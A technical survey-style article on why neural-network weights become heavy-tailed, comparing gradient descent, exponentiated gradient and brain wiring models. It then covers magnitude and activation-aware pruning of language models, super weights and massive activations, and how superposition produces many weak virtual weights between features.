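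Some experimental support comes from Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, who repeated their regression simulations with RMSProp, an optimiser that uses the same kind of division. Nearly all the estimates of α were about 2, which they interpreted as Gaussian behaviour. However, they applied the estimator to averages over 500 steps, and such averages become approximately Gaussian whenever the tail index of the weights is above 2. The result is therefore evidence against infinite variance, but it is equally compatible with a tail index of 3.

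Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, can raise or lower α. Hodgkinson and Mahoney include it in A and list it among the factors that make tails heavier. They are right when a step overshoots, because A is then negative. For example, an exaggerated decay of 0.1 per step moves A from −1.2 to −1.3, and α falls from 3.6 to 2.4. But in a neural network, the loss can also curve downwards, so a step pushes the weight further out on the same side. A is then positive, the same decay reduces it from 1.2 to 1.1, and α rises to 7.3. In the version of Adam most common for language models, the decay multiplies weights by a factor that doesn't depend on the batch, so it adds no multiplicative noise.

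The theorem also assumes a constant learning rate and unlimited training. A limited number of steps restricts how far the tail can extend, though a weight in the example can become enormous within a few dozen steps. The learning rate matters more, because developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 in the original example gives A = 0.95 or 0.75, so every step shrinks the weight. A weight that had become a hundred times too large would return to its normal size in about 27 steps. The proof for linear regression also assumes that training uses each example only once, which is closer to how language models are trained than to how image classifiers are.

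Random multiplication is therefore a poor explanation for the outlier in Pythia-70m. The model's developers used Adam, and the outlier was already close to its final size early in training. If the weight had grown large by chance, it would probably have shrunk over the many steps that followed. It seems more likely that the gradient kept this weight large.

### Additive and multiplicative updates

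Even without overshoots, the update rule affects how unequal the weights become. Gradient descent adds a number to each weight, and if the total change is a sum of many small, nearly independent steps, the central limit theorem makes it approximately Gaussian. An alternative called exponentiated gradient multiplies each weight instead:

w' = w × exp(−η·g·sign(w))

where g is the gradient. This adds −ηg to the logarithm of a positive weight, so many small steps make the change in the logarithm Gaussian, and weights that start out equal become lognormal.

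Suppose each weight receives 900 random steps of +0.1 or −0.1. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √900 = 3. If the steps add to the weights, the changes are Gaussian, and the largest 1% of them make up 3.6% of the total magnitude, as they would after any large number of steps. If the steps add to the logarithms of the weights, the weights are lognormal with σ = 3, and the largest 1% make up 75% of the total. After only 100 steps, σ would be 1 and the largest 1% would make up 9%.

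Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues (2023), in *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity*, place gradient descent and exponentiated gradient in a family called mirror descent. Each rule applies a function to the weights, takes an ordinary gradient step, and then reverses the function. The function determines what counts as a large change. Gradient descent leaves the weights untransformed, so moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.2 is as large a change as moving it from 1.0 to 1.1. Exponentiated gradient uses the logarithm, so the first change is much larger because it doubles the weight.

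Researchers proved that in linear regression, the total change in the transformed weights is approximately Gaussian, largely regardless of the loss function and the data. The proof requires weak correlations between distant inputs and far fewer examples than weights. They then tested the idea on deeper networks by training each of ten pretrained image classifiers, with 0.3 to 53.4 million parameters, on a small set of new photographs. The changes were close to Gaussian when the transformation matched the update rule. The logarithm gave the best fit for networks trained with exponentiated gradient and the worst for those trained with the other rules.

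However, the theorem applies only in the lazy regime, where the weights change little relative to their starting values. A network whose weights start out Gaussian will therefore stay roughly Gaussian under either rule, so the theorem can't explain how exponentiated gradient would make them lognormal. The informal argument about adding many small steps can explain this, but only if the steps are roughly independent throughout training.

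The same limitation applies to language models. Adam's updates are additive, which fits the nearly Gaussian middle of most weight matrices in Pythia. But training replaced nearly all the values in those matrices, so the training was far from lazy. The heavier-tailed query and key matrices of the OLMo models show that additive training doesn't always preserve a Gaussian shape.

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2020) took multiplicative rules beyond small demonstrations in *Learning compositional functions via multiplicative weight updates*, where they developed a multiplicative version of Adam and trained modern architectures with it. The method in *Faster Biological Gradient Descent Learning* (2020) falls between additive and multiplicative rules. It keeps additive steps but gives larger weights a higher learning rate, which encourages each unit to form strong connections to only a handful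 of others.

### Large weights that the task requires

Some tasks can't be solved without a few large weights. If only one of 1,000 independent inputs predicts the target, every accurate linear model gives that input a large weight and gives the other 999 inputs weights near zero. If the target is the average of all 1,000 inputs, every accurate linear model has 1,000 weights near 0.001. The update rule affects how quickly training finds these weights, but it doesn't change which weights make the model accurate.

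The learning rule matters more when several sets of weights solve the task. Suppose two inputs are always identical, the correct output equals their shared value, and their weights start at 0.1 and 0.01. Any two weights that sum to 1 solve this task. Gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights and ends at 0.545 and 0.455, while exponentiated gradient multiplies both by the same factor and ends at about 0.91 and 0.09. Real data often contains redundant inputs, such as neighbouring pixels with similar values, so a heavy tail may depend on both the task and the rule.

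*Brain-like learning with exponentiated gradients* (Cornford, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) connects sparse inputs with heavy-tailed weights. According to the abstract of a talk on this work at CNS 2026, a computational neuroscience conference, exponentiated gradient produces lognormal weights and outperforms gradient descent when only a few input signals are relevant. This is consistent with the idea that such tasks call for a few large weights. It doesn't show that sparse data produce heavy tails under gradient descent. Testing that would require training the same network on sparse and dense versions of a task and comparing the weights.

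A sparse task needs large weights only if the relevant quantity is represented by a single unit. If a feature is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, a unit can read it with 4,096 weights of magnitude 1/64, none of which is unusually large. The task could therefore produce heavy-tailed virtual weights in a model whose stored weights look Gaussian.

### Heavy tails in brains

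Neuroscientists have often found that the strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons, follow a lognormal distribution. Pogodin and colleagues cite measurements by Song and colleagues (2005), among others, and a review by Buzsáki and Mizuseki (2014) of how skewed distributions affect brain networks. Loewenstein and colleagues (2011) found that the distribution in the auditory cortex of rodents stayed lognormal over time while individual synapses changed multiplicatively, although the animals were not learning a particular task.

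The distribution of weights alone doesn't identify the learning rule. More recent data from Dorkenwald and colleagues (2022) look like a mixture of two lognormals. Pogodin and colleagues reproduced this distribution with two different rules, each with its own starting weights. One was exponentiated gradient and the other was not multiplicative. They argue that the data still rule out ordinary gradient descent. But that conclusion also depends on the assumed starting weights, because if synapses began with this distribution, small enough additive changes would barely alter it.

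Heavy tails can also arise without gradient-based training. *Scale-free behavior of weight distributions of connectomes* (Cirunay, Ódor and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Lynn, Holmes and Palmer (2024) that prunes connections at random and then adds new ones, either at random or preferentially where connections are already strong. This preference is a simple form of Hebbian learning, in which neurons that are active together strengthen their connection.

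In a simplified version, pruning removes a randomly chosen connection completely and redistributes its strength, a fraction p of it in proportion to existing strength and the rest evenly. If time is scaled so that each connection is pruned once per unit on average, a connection of strength s grows at the rate ps + (1 − p)m until it is pruned, where m is the mean strength. Old connections grow roughly as e^(pt), while the chance of surviving to age t is e^(−t). The probability of exceeding a large strength x therefore falls as x^(−1/p), a power law with tail index 1/p.

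With p = ½ the tail index is 2. Cirunay and colleagues found close to this in wiring data from humans, flies and mice, with density exponents of 3.0 to 3.7, or tail indices of 2.0 to 2.7. Each of their weights is the number of links between two neurons or two small volumes of brain tissue, so it is not directly comparable with the strength of a single synapse.

In this model, as in stochastic gradient descent with overshoots, large connections tend to grow in proportion to their size, while an additive term keeps small ones from disappearing. The comparison with brains supports the claim that proportional growth is enough to produce heavy tails. But it gives little reason to expect lognormal weights in a transformer, because Adam's steps are not proportional to the weights, and Ding found that the lognormal was almost never the best fit.

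Other researchers study the effects of heavy tails by imposing them on artificial recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave untrained networks random weights from stable distributions. As they scaled up the weights, the networks' activity went from dying out to fluctuating chaotically. Networks with heavier tails stayed near the boundary between these two behaviors, which many theorists consider a good regime for computation, over a wider range of scales. But their activity had fewer independent dimensions.

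*Biologically plausible heavy-tailed connectivity enhances generalizations on cognitive tasks*, a 2026 conference poster by Jiao, He and Zhou, describes recurrent networks trained with their weights constrained to be lognormal. These networks generalised better than four kinds of baseline on two tasks that involve reproducing time intervals. Their connections were also effectively low-rank, meaning that a few directions carried most of the strength. The constrained networks differed from ordinary ones in other ways, such as having separate excitatory and inhibitory units. One baseline shared all these features except the lognormal weights, so it provides the fairest test of whether the weight distribution itself helped.

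## What happens when weights are removed by size

Deleting the small weights is the most direct test of whether the large ones are enough for a network to work. In magnitude pruning, an engineer sets the weights with the smallest absolute values in a trained network to zero and checks how well it still performs. The fraction of weights removed is called the sparsity. Engineers usually prune to save memory and computation, but the results are also evidence of how well a weight's size indicates its importance.

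### Why heavy tails should help

Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of many independent inputs with mean zero and equal variance. Deleting some of its weights produces an average squared error equal to the sum of the squared deleted weights times the variance of one input. As a fraction of the unit's original variance, this error equals the deleted weights' share of the squared norm (the sum of all the squared weights). Under these assumptions, deleting the smallest weights does the least damage at any given sparsity. A heavy tail reduces the damage further, because the small weights account for less of the squared norm.

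For Gaussian weights, the smallest 90% lie within c = 1.645 standard deviations of zero. Their share of the squared norm is

0.9 − 2cφ(c) ≈ 0.56

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. If the magnitudes are lognormal, squaring them doubles σ, and the share of the smallest 90% is

Φ(1.282 − 2σ)

With σ = 1 this is Φ(−0.718), or about 24%. The table gives the deleted share of the squared norm at four levels of sparsity.

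| Distribution of weights | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.5% | 7% | 22% | 56% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.0% | 5% | 15% | 43% |
| Laplace | 0.6% | 3% | 12% | 40% |
| Lognormal magnitudes, σ = 1 | 0.6% | 2% | 7% | 24% |

A heavy tail makes a large difference to how much of the squared norm is lost at 90% sparsity, but not at 30%, where even Gaussian weights lose only 1.5%. If a network still works after the smallest third of its weights are removed, that is therefore not evidence of a heavy tail.

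Ding found that the middle of the weight distribution is nearly Gaussian for most matrices in large language models, so the Gaussian row is the best guide for them. Isolated outliers make little difference, because even the largest weight in Pythia-70m adds less than 0.1% to the squared norm of its block.

In *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning*, Isik, Weissman and No (2022) calculated the fewest bits needed to describe Laplace-distributed weights with an average absolute error of at most D. The optimal description sets a fraction (D/m)² of the weights to exactly zero, where m is their mean magnitude. If the tolerated error is half the mean magnitude, a quarter of the weights become zero. The best compression scheme therefore prunes weights even though pruning isn't a requirement. This result depends on both the distribution and the measure of error. For Gaussian weights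 and squared error, the optimal description contains no exact zeros.

### A theorem about very large networks

Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2021) formalized the link between heavy tails and pruning in *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Their theorem applies when the weights have a tail index α below 2, and therefore infinite variance, and are nearly independent within each layer. Under these conditions, for any chosen sparsity below 100% and any error tolerance, magnitude pruning of a large enough network will almost certainly reach that sparsity while keeping the error within the tolerance.

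A short calculation shows why. Take n independent weights of this kind and delete the smallest 90%. None of the deleted weights exceeds the 90th percentile, so the sum of their squares grows at most in proportion to n. The sum of all the squares grows faster, roughly as n^(2/α), because larger samples contain ever more extreme values. The deleted share of the squared norm therefore shrinks roughly as

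n^(1 − 2/α)

If the variance is finite, both sums grow in proportion to n, so the deleted share approaches a constant like those in the table. The theorem therefore doesn't cover lognormal weights, or Student-t weights with more than two degrees of freedom, no matter how large the network is.

Even when α is below 2, the network needed to make the deleted share small may be too large to build. With α = 1, doubling the number of weights halves the share. But Barsbey and colleagues estimated α at about 1.95 for a typical layer of one of their image classifiers. At that value, halving the share requires about 550 billion (2³⁹) times as many weights.

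The theorem also assumes that stochastic gradient descent gives weights that are both independent and heavy-tailed. This is its most important assumption, and nobody had proved it. Earlier work had proved a form of independence for networks with one hidden layer, but with finite variance. *Implicit Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks Trained with Heavy-Tailed SGD* (Wan, 2023) filled part of this gap by proving that adding heavy-tailed noise to every training step makes a network with one hidden layer compressible. This result applies to a modified training method, so it doesn't explain why ordinary networks tolerate pruning.

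The experiments support a weaker claim. Barsbey and colleagues trained image classifiers with 9 to 27 million parameters at a range of learning rates and two batch sizes, then pruned them without retraining. Networks with a lower estimated α, and so a heavier tail, kept more of their accuracy at the same sparsity. However, they varied the tail by changing the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which may also have made the trained networks' loss less sensitive to any change in the weights. Adding random noise of the same size as the pruning error to the weights would have helped separate the two explanations.

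### Curvature and input size

Size would be a good guide to importance if the loss were equally sensitive to every weight. In 1990, LeCun, Denker and Solla dropped this assumption in *Optimal Brain Damage*. They approximated the change in loss when each weight w_i changes by δ_i:

ΔL ≈ Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ h_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} h_ij δ_i δ_j

Here g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, h_ii is its curvature, and h_ij describes how two weights interact. At the end of training the slopes are close to zero, so the first sum drops out. LeCun and his co-authors also ignored the interactions. Deleting weight i means setting δ_i = −w_i, which gives its saliency:

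s_i = ½ h_ii w_i²

Magnitude pruning ranks weights in the same order as saliency only if the curvature is the same for every weight. If a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled without changing the computation, the saliencies stay the same, because each curvature is divided by the factor that multiplies the squared weight.

Computing curvature for billions of weights is expensive, so methods for language models usually work on one layer at a time and try to preserve its output. If a layer computes Σ_j W_ij x_j for unit i, deleting W_ij changes the result by W_ij x_j on each token. Over a sample of text, the summed squared error is W_ij² ‖x_j‖², where ‖x_j‖ is the root of the summed squares of input j. Its square root is the score used by a method called Wanda:

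S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖x_j‖

Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value times the norm of its input, ‖x_j‖. A weight of 0.1 on an input of norm 30 scores 3, while a weight of 0.9 on an input of norm 1 scores 0.9. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight first, even though its Wanda score is higher. Optimal Brain Damage would rank the weights the same way as Wanda if the loss were the squared error in the layer's output, because the curvature would then be 2‖x_j‖². Wanda compares only weights that enter the same unit and removes the same fraction from each unit.

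Neither score accounts for interactions between weights. Suppose two inputs are always 1, their weights are 10 and −9, and the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The saliencies are 50 and 40.5, but deleting both weights raises the loss by only 0.5, because they nearly cancel. If both weights are 0.5 instead, each has a saliency of 0.125, and deleting both raises the loss by 0.5, twice the sum of the saliencies.

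SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) uses the interaction terms between weights to adjust the surviving weights after each deletion. If two inputs are always equal and each has a weight of 0.5, it can delete one weight and raise the other to 1 without causing any error. This helps compression, but the surviving weight no longer has the value it had in the original network.

### How the methods compare on language models

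The usual measure of damage is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss in nats per token. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Wanda, compares magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.68 for the full model to 17.29 after magnitude pruning, 7.26 after Wanda and 7.22 after SparseGPT. Magnitude pruning therefore raised the loss by 1.11 nats per token, and the other two methods raised it by about 0.25.

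At a given sparsity, magnitude pruning removes the least squared norm possible from a matrix. Wanda therefore removed at least as much squared norm as magnitude pruning, but did less than a quarter of the damage. Which connections this model can lose depends heavily on the size of their inputs, and adjusting the remaining weights adds little at 50% sparsity.

The adjustment helps more at higher sparsity. With 70% of the weights removed, the perplexity of LLaMA-7B is about 86 with Wanda and 26 with SparseGPT, while magnitude pruning makes the model useless. These numbers come from *Outlier Weighed Layerwise Sparsity* (Yin and colleagues, 2023), which also shows that varying the fraction removed from each layer works better than keeping it the same. Its method, OWL, counts the weights in each layer whose Wanda score is many times the layer's average and removes a smaller fraction from layers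 with more of them. This lowered the perplexity to about 25 with Wanda and 19 with SparseGPT.

AlphaPruning, a method from 2024, sets the sparsity of each layer from its spectrum. It fits a power law to the eigenvalues and removes a smaller share of the weights from layers with heavier tails, using a heavy tail as a sign that a layer has learned a lot. A theorem by Barsbey and colleagues suggests the opposite, that heavier-tailed layers can lose more, but their main result concerns the sizes of individual weights rather than the spectrum. A layer can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without heavy-tailed weights, as the earlier example of a matrix with Gaussian entries and a power-law spectrum shows.

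*The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that optimises the model's own loss under a sparsity constraint, instead of preserving each layer's output. The method also changes the values of the weights it keeps. At 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity 7.8 times lower with this method than with the best earlier one. That ratio overstates the method's advantage, because the earlier methods already performed very poorly at such high sparsity.

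How many weights a model can lose without retraining depends on the model and on how much damage is acceptable. Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) found that pretrained transformers can lose 30–50% of their weights to magnitude pruning before performance drops sharply, according to a summary in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026). The LLaMA-7B result suggests that the upper end of this range is too high for some models. The pattern fits the Gaussian row of the table, where pruning removes 1.5% of the squared norm at 30% sparsity and 22% at 70%.

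### Single weights that disable a model

In some language models, deleting a single weight can leave the model unable to produce sensible text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call such weights super weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. The one in Llama-7B is in the third layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the results of the feed-forward hidden units back to the residual stream. It connects hidden unit 7003 to dimension 3968 of the stream.

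Yu and colleagues deleted this super weight. For comparison, they kept it and deleted the 7,000 other weights with the largest magnitudes. In a third test, they deleted the super weight but restored the very large activation it normally produces. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the increase in loss calculated from that perplexity.

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity | Increase in loss (nats) |
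|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 | – |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 | 0.07 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 | 5.36 |
| Without the super weight, large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 | 4.84 |

Random guessing would average about 29% on these benchmarks, so the model without its super weight does only slightly better than chance. Deleting the weight also shifts probability towards very common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigns 81.4% probability to "cold". Without the weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

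A super weight isn't necessarily the largest weight in its model, so sorting by size doesn't reliably find it. Yu and colleagues instead ran a single prompt and looked for a spike in both the inputs and the outputs of a down-projection. The positions of the input and output spikes identify the hidden unit and the stream dimension, respectively, which together give the weight's row and column. They then deleted that weight and repeated the search until the spikes were mostly gone. Most of their models had three or fewer super weights, and the maximum was six.

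Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the effect in five models using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In OLMo-1B, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. They also tested five models without published positions, including Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B, by deleting two of the largest down-projection weights in each. This had no measurable effect, even in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose largest weights are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 compared with 0.83).

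They concluded that some language models have no super weights. But the experiment doesn't establish this, because they never searched the five unaffected models for activation spikes. It does show that a very large weight can be unimportant, the converse of what Yu and colleagues found.

### What the super weight does

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already described the activation that a super weight produces. The paper reports a handful of values in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. These large values occur in only two dimensions, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

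The sizes of these activations barely depend on the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero, perplexity became too large to compute and average accuracy fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same four to their averages over 100 texts instead left perplexity at 5.47 and changed accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The model's performance therefore depends on these values being present, but hardly at all on how they vary between texts. They function as a bias, a constant added regardless of the input.

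Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced the pathway in the same model. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention passes on its vector without averaging it with others. That unusual vector strongly activates hidden unit 7890 in the second layer. Most of this unit's outgoing weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one to dimension 2533. The weight from this unit to dimension 2533 is the super weight that Yu and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B.

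Layers only add to the residual stream, so the massive activation persists until late layers cancel it. Its main effect comes from normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a fixed length before a layer receives it. When a 4,096-dimensional vector contains values of about 2,600 and 1,500, normalisation reduces a typical value of 0.2 to about 0.004. This removes almost everything specific to the token, so later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the first word was.

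Many attention heads use this constant vector to absorb surplus attention, because the shares of attention that a head gives to the tokens must sum to 1 even when none of the tokens is relevant. Researchers call a token that collects the surplus an attention sink. According to the summary in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), sinks are useful because they stop attention from mixing the tokens' representations too much.

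Li and colleagues tested the early part of this account by preventing the token at position 10 from attending to any earlier token, and that token also became a sink. Amplifying how far its attention output deviated from the average had the same effect. Scaling up the whole output vector did not, which rules out the explanation that any large vector attracts attention.

The super weight is the narrowest point of this pathway, but it doesn't determine which tokens use the pathway. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that a token triggers the massive activations when its vector aligns with a particular direction. Wang (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, likewise identifies the trigger as the leading singular vector of a matrix that approximates the layer's computation. Many weights together define such a direction,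 and none of them is indispensable. Deleting individual weights therefore reveals the super weight at the end of the pathway but misses the part that selects tokens.

### A specific mechanism or general upkeep

A weight whose removal ruins performance on every benchmark could be part of many specific mechanisms or of none. Most of the evidence suggests that super weights support the model's processing in general. The activation they produce is nearly constant across texts, so it can't help the model choose between "cold" and "hot" as the next word. Other computations have adapted to its presence and fail without it.

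Training experiments also suggest that the arrangement is a side effect of the usual transformer design. Sun, Chen and colleagues added explicit, learnable biases to the attention mechanism, and massive activations no longer formed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the normalisation. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. Adding another normalisation after each block and changing how attention normalises its inputs reduced the largest activation to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. The attention sinks survived, so they must have formed in another way.

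The massive activation may not explain all the damage from deleting a super weight. Yu and colleagues estimate that restoring the activation recovers about 42% of the lost quality. But two of the seven accuracies they published for the restored model match the original model's to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. The recovery is about 31% on the other five benchmarks, and only about 10% when measured by loss on Wikipedia text.

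Part of the gap may arise because only a single activation value was restored. The super weight acts on every token, and in some models massive activations also occur at punctuation, so other values could still be missing. The weight may also have functions that nobody has identified. Deleting it and restoring its average contribution at every token would help distinguish these explanations.

Retraining experiments by Subramanian and colleagues are consistent with the idea that the rest of the network depends on its large weights staying the same. When they trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 61% to 26%, which is about chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen down-projection weights instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, though this comparison was run only once. Nearly all of the 4,096 largest weights are not super weights as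 Yu and colleagues define them, so the results are evidence about large weights in general.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar concentration in models that send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, or experts. Removing a very small number of these experts greatly reduces performance, especially in mathematical reasoning. General damage to the model would also hurt long calculations most, because one wrong step can spoil the answer, so the result doesn't show that these experts specialize in mathematics.

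A large measured effect is not enough to show that a component belongs to the pathway behind a particular behaviour. Deleting a super weight would damage subject–verb agreement, arithmetic and translation alike, so it would rank at the top for each. Replacing a component's activation with its average instead of zero removes most such cases, because a constant activation then keeps its value. A massive activation therefore appears indispensable when replaced with zero and irrelevant when replaced with its average.

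### What a surviving subnetwork shows

The best-known claim about pruned networks is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. The hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork that, trained alone from those same starting weights, can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. To find such a "winning ticket", they trained the network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and repeated the process. In small image classifiers, the winning tickets were often less than a fifth of the original size. They trained worse from new random starting weights, so their success depended on the original starting weights as well as on which connections were kept.

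This shows that a small network can learn the task, but not that the dense network used those connections to perform it. Training changes the values of the remaining weights, which may then perform computations that previously depended on the deleted ones. The same concern applies to any pruning method that retrains or adjusts the remaining weights, including SparseGPT.

Redundancy causes a similar problem even when the remaining weights keep their values. Suppose two hidden units do the same job and the next layer responds if either is active. Magnitude pruning might delete the slightly weaker unit and leave the output unchanged, but with slightly different weights it would have deleted the other. Someone examining the pruned network would be right that one unit is sufficient, but might wrongly conclude that the dense network relied on that unit alone.

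Pruning can also change what a network represents. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares the features of three small language models before and after pruning by magnitude or with Wanda, at up to 60% sparsity. The features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. Rarely active features survived pruning much better than common ones. The rank correlation between how often features were active and how often they survived was −0.8 or stronger in 15 of 17 conditions.

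A missing feature doesn't always mean that the pruned model lost it, because two autoencoders can divide the same activations in different ways. This study trained each autoencoder three to five times, which helps to show how much of the difference comes from the autoencoders. But if the features most often active in the dense network were consistently the most likely to be missing, that would be a serious problem for anyone using a pruned network to study the original.

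## Why almost every pair of features is weakly connected

Pruning acts on stored weights, but researchers usually describe a mechanism in terms of features, and a transformer doesn't store the connections between features. Researchers have to compute these connections as virtual weights, almost none of which are exactly zero. Many are nonzero only because the features share dimensions.

### Computing a virtual weight

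Each feature has a writing vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, and a reading vector, which determines how strongly the stream activates it. Turner, Wu and Batson took both vectors from a transcoder, which replaces a network layer with a wider one that has only a few units active at a time. Input tokens also have writing vectors, and output tokens have reading vectors.

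The virtual weight from one feature to another is the dot product of the first feature's writing vector and the second feature's reading vector. If the writing vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the reading vector is (1, −0.5, 2), the virtual weight is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.2. If the first feature has an activation of 5, it adds 1 to the second feature's total.

When an attention head carries the signal from one token to another, the head's value and output matrices go between the two vectors:

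V = rᵀ W_O W_V w

Here w is the writing vector and r is the reading vector. V is fixed, but the contribution also depends on how much attention the head gives to the first token, which varies with the text. Normalisation adds another varying factor, which Elhage and colleagues set aside as a changing scale. Turner, Wu and Batson trained their model without normalisation, which makes the products exact.

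### More features than dimensions

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A model can represent more than m features if their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this superposition.

For example, three features fit in two dimensions if their vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is then −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, reading out all three gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the result is correct. If the first two are both active, each with a value of 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the model underestimates both. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active.

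Some overlap is unavoidable. For k vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up, on average, to at least

k/m − 1

The formula follows from the k by k matrix of all the dot products. Its eigenvalues sum to k, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of the matrix's squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at k²/m. The diagonal entries, which are each feature's dot product with itself, contribute k to this sum. Dividing the rest by the number of features gives the formula. For the three features above, it gives 0.5, the sum of two overlaps of (−0.5)². For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, it gives 15, compared with 1 for a feature's squared overlap with itself.

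When features overlap, strengthening one feature's connection to an output also changes the connections of the others. Suppose training strengthens the connection from feature A to an output by adding A's writing vector to the output's reading vector. The virtual weight from A rises by 1, and the virtual weight from any other feature B changes by the dot product of A's and B's writing vectors. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this weight superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

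Training can't set each virtual weight separately. There are 16.8 million virtual weights between 4,096 features and 4,096 outputs, but the vectors that determine them contain only 2.1 million numbers.

### What chance alone produces

Random vectors give a baseline for the strength of an accidental connection. Given two random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first lies along an axis. Their dot product is then the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second vector's m coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/m, and the typical size of the dot product is 1/√m. The stream in Turner, Wu and Batson's model has 256 dimensions, which gives a typical size of 1/16, or 0.0625.

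The dot products are approximately Gaussian. The table shows how many of the 16.8 million pairs between two random sets of 4,096 vectors we expect to have dot products of different sizes.

| Size of the dot product | Share of pairs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 13% | 2.1 million |
| Above 0.1 | 11% | 1.8 million |
| Above 0.2 | 0.13% | 21,000 |
| Above 0.3 | 0.0001% | 16 |

The largest dot product is about 0.33, more than five times the typical size. A given pair has a nonzero dot product with probability 1.

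Accidental connections can be even stronger when an output has several real ones. Suppose an output's reading vector is the sum of ten features' writing vectors, so that each of the ten has a virtual weight of about 1. The other 4,086 features would have virtual weights to this output with a typical size of √10/16, or about 0.2, and the largest would be about 0.7. Someone reading the weights from largest to smallest could easily mistake that one for an eleventh real connection.

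### How trained features differ from random ones

Training can hardly reduce the total overlap below this baseline. For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the unavoidable total of 15 corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.0605, only 3% less than for random vectors. But training can easily increase the overlap. If the features used only 64 of the 256 dimensions, their typical overlap would be 1/8. Elhage and colleagues found that the token vectors of large models were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, so the random baseline is probably too low for them.

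Training also affects which pairs overlap. In small models with independent, equally sparse features, Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that the features often formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, with each group at right angles to the others. Most connections in such a model are exactly zero, but those within a group are much stronger than they would be by chance. The researchers suspected that this geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

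Training places features that tend to be active together at right angles if there is room, and otherwise gives them positive overlaps. Features that rarely occur together tend to get negative overlaps, whose effect a ReLU can remove. Olah, Turner and Conerly trained a toy model with two sets of 100 features that never occurred together. The connections between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. These virtual weights can be large because their sources are never active at the same time as their targets, so they do no harm in training.

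Positive overlaps can even be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia. They trained networks to compress these records into far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. "December" and "Christmas" had a positive overlap, so the presence of "December" in a passage helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

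With 200 dimensions, related words formed distinct clusters. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. They attribute this to the size of the weights each arrangement needs. Keeping every word distinct and filtering out the interference requires a sum of squared weights close to the number of words, while exploiting the correlations requires a sum only as large as the number of dimensions, so weight decay favours the second arrangement.

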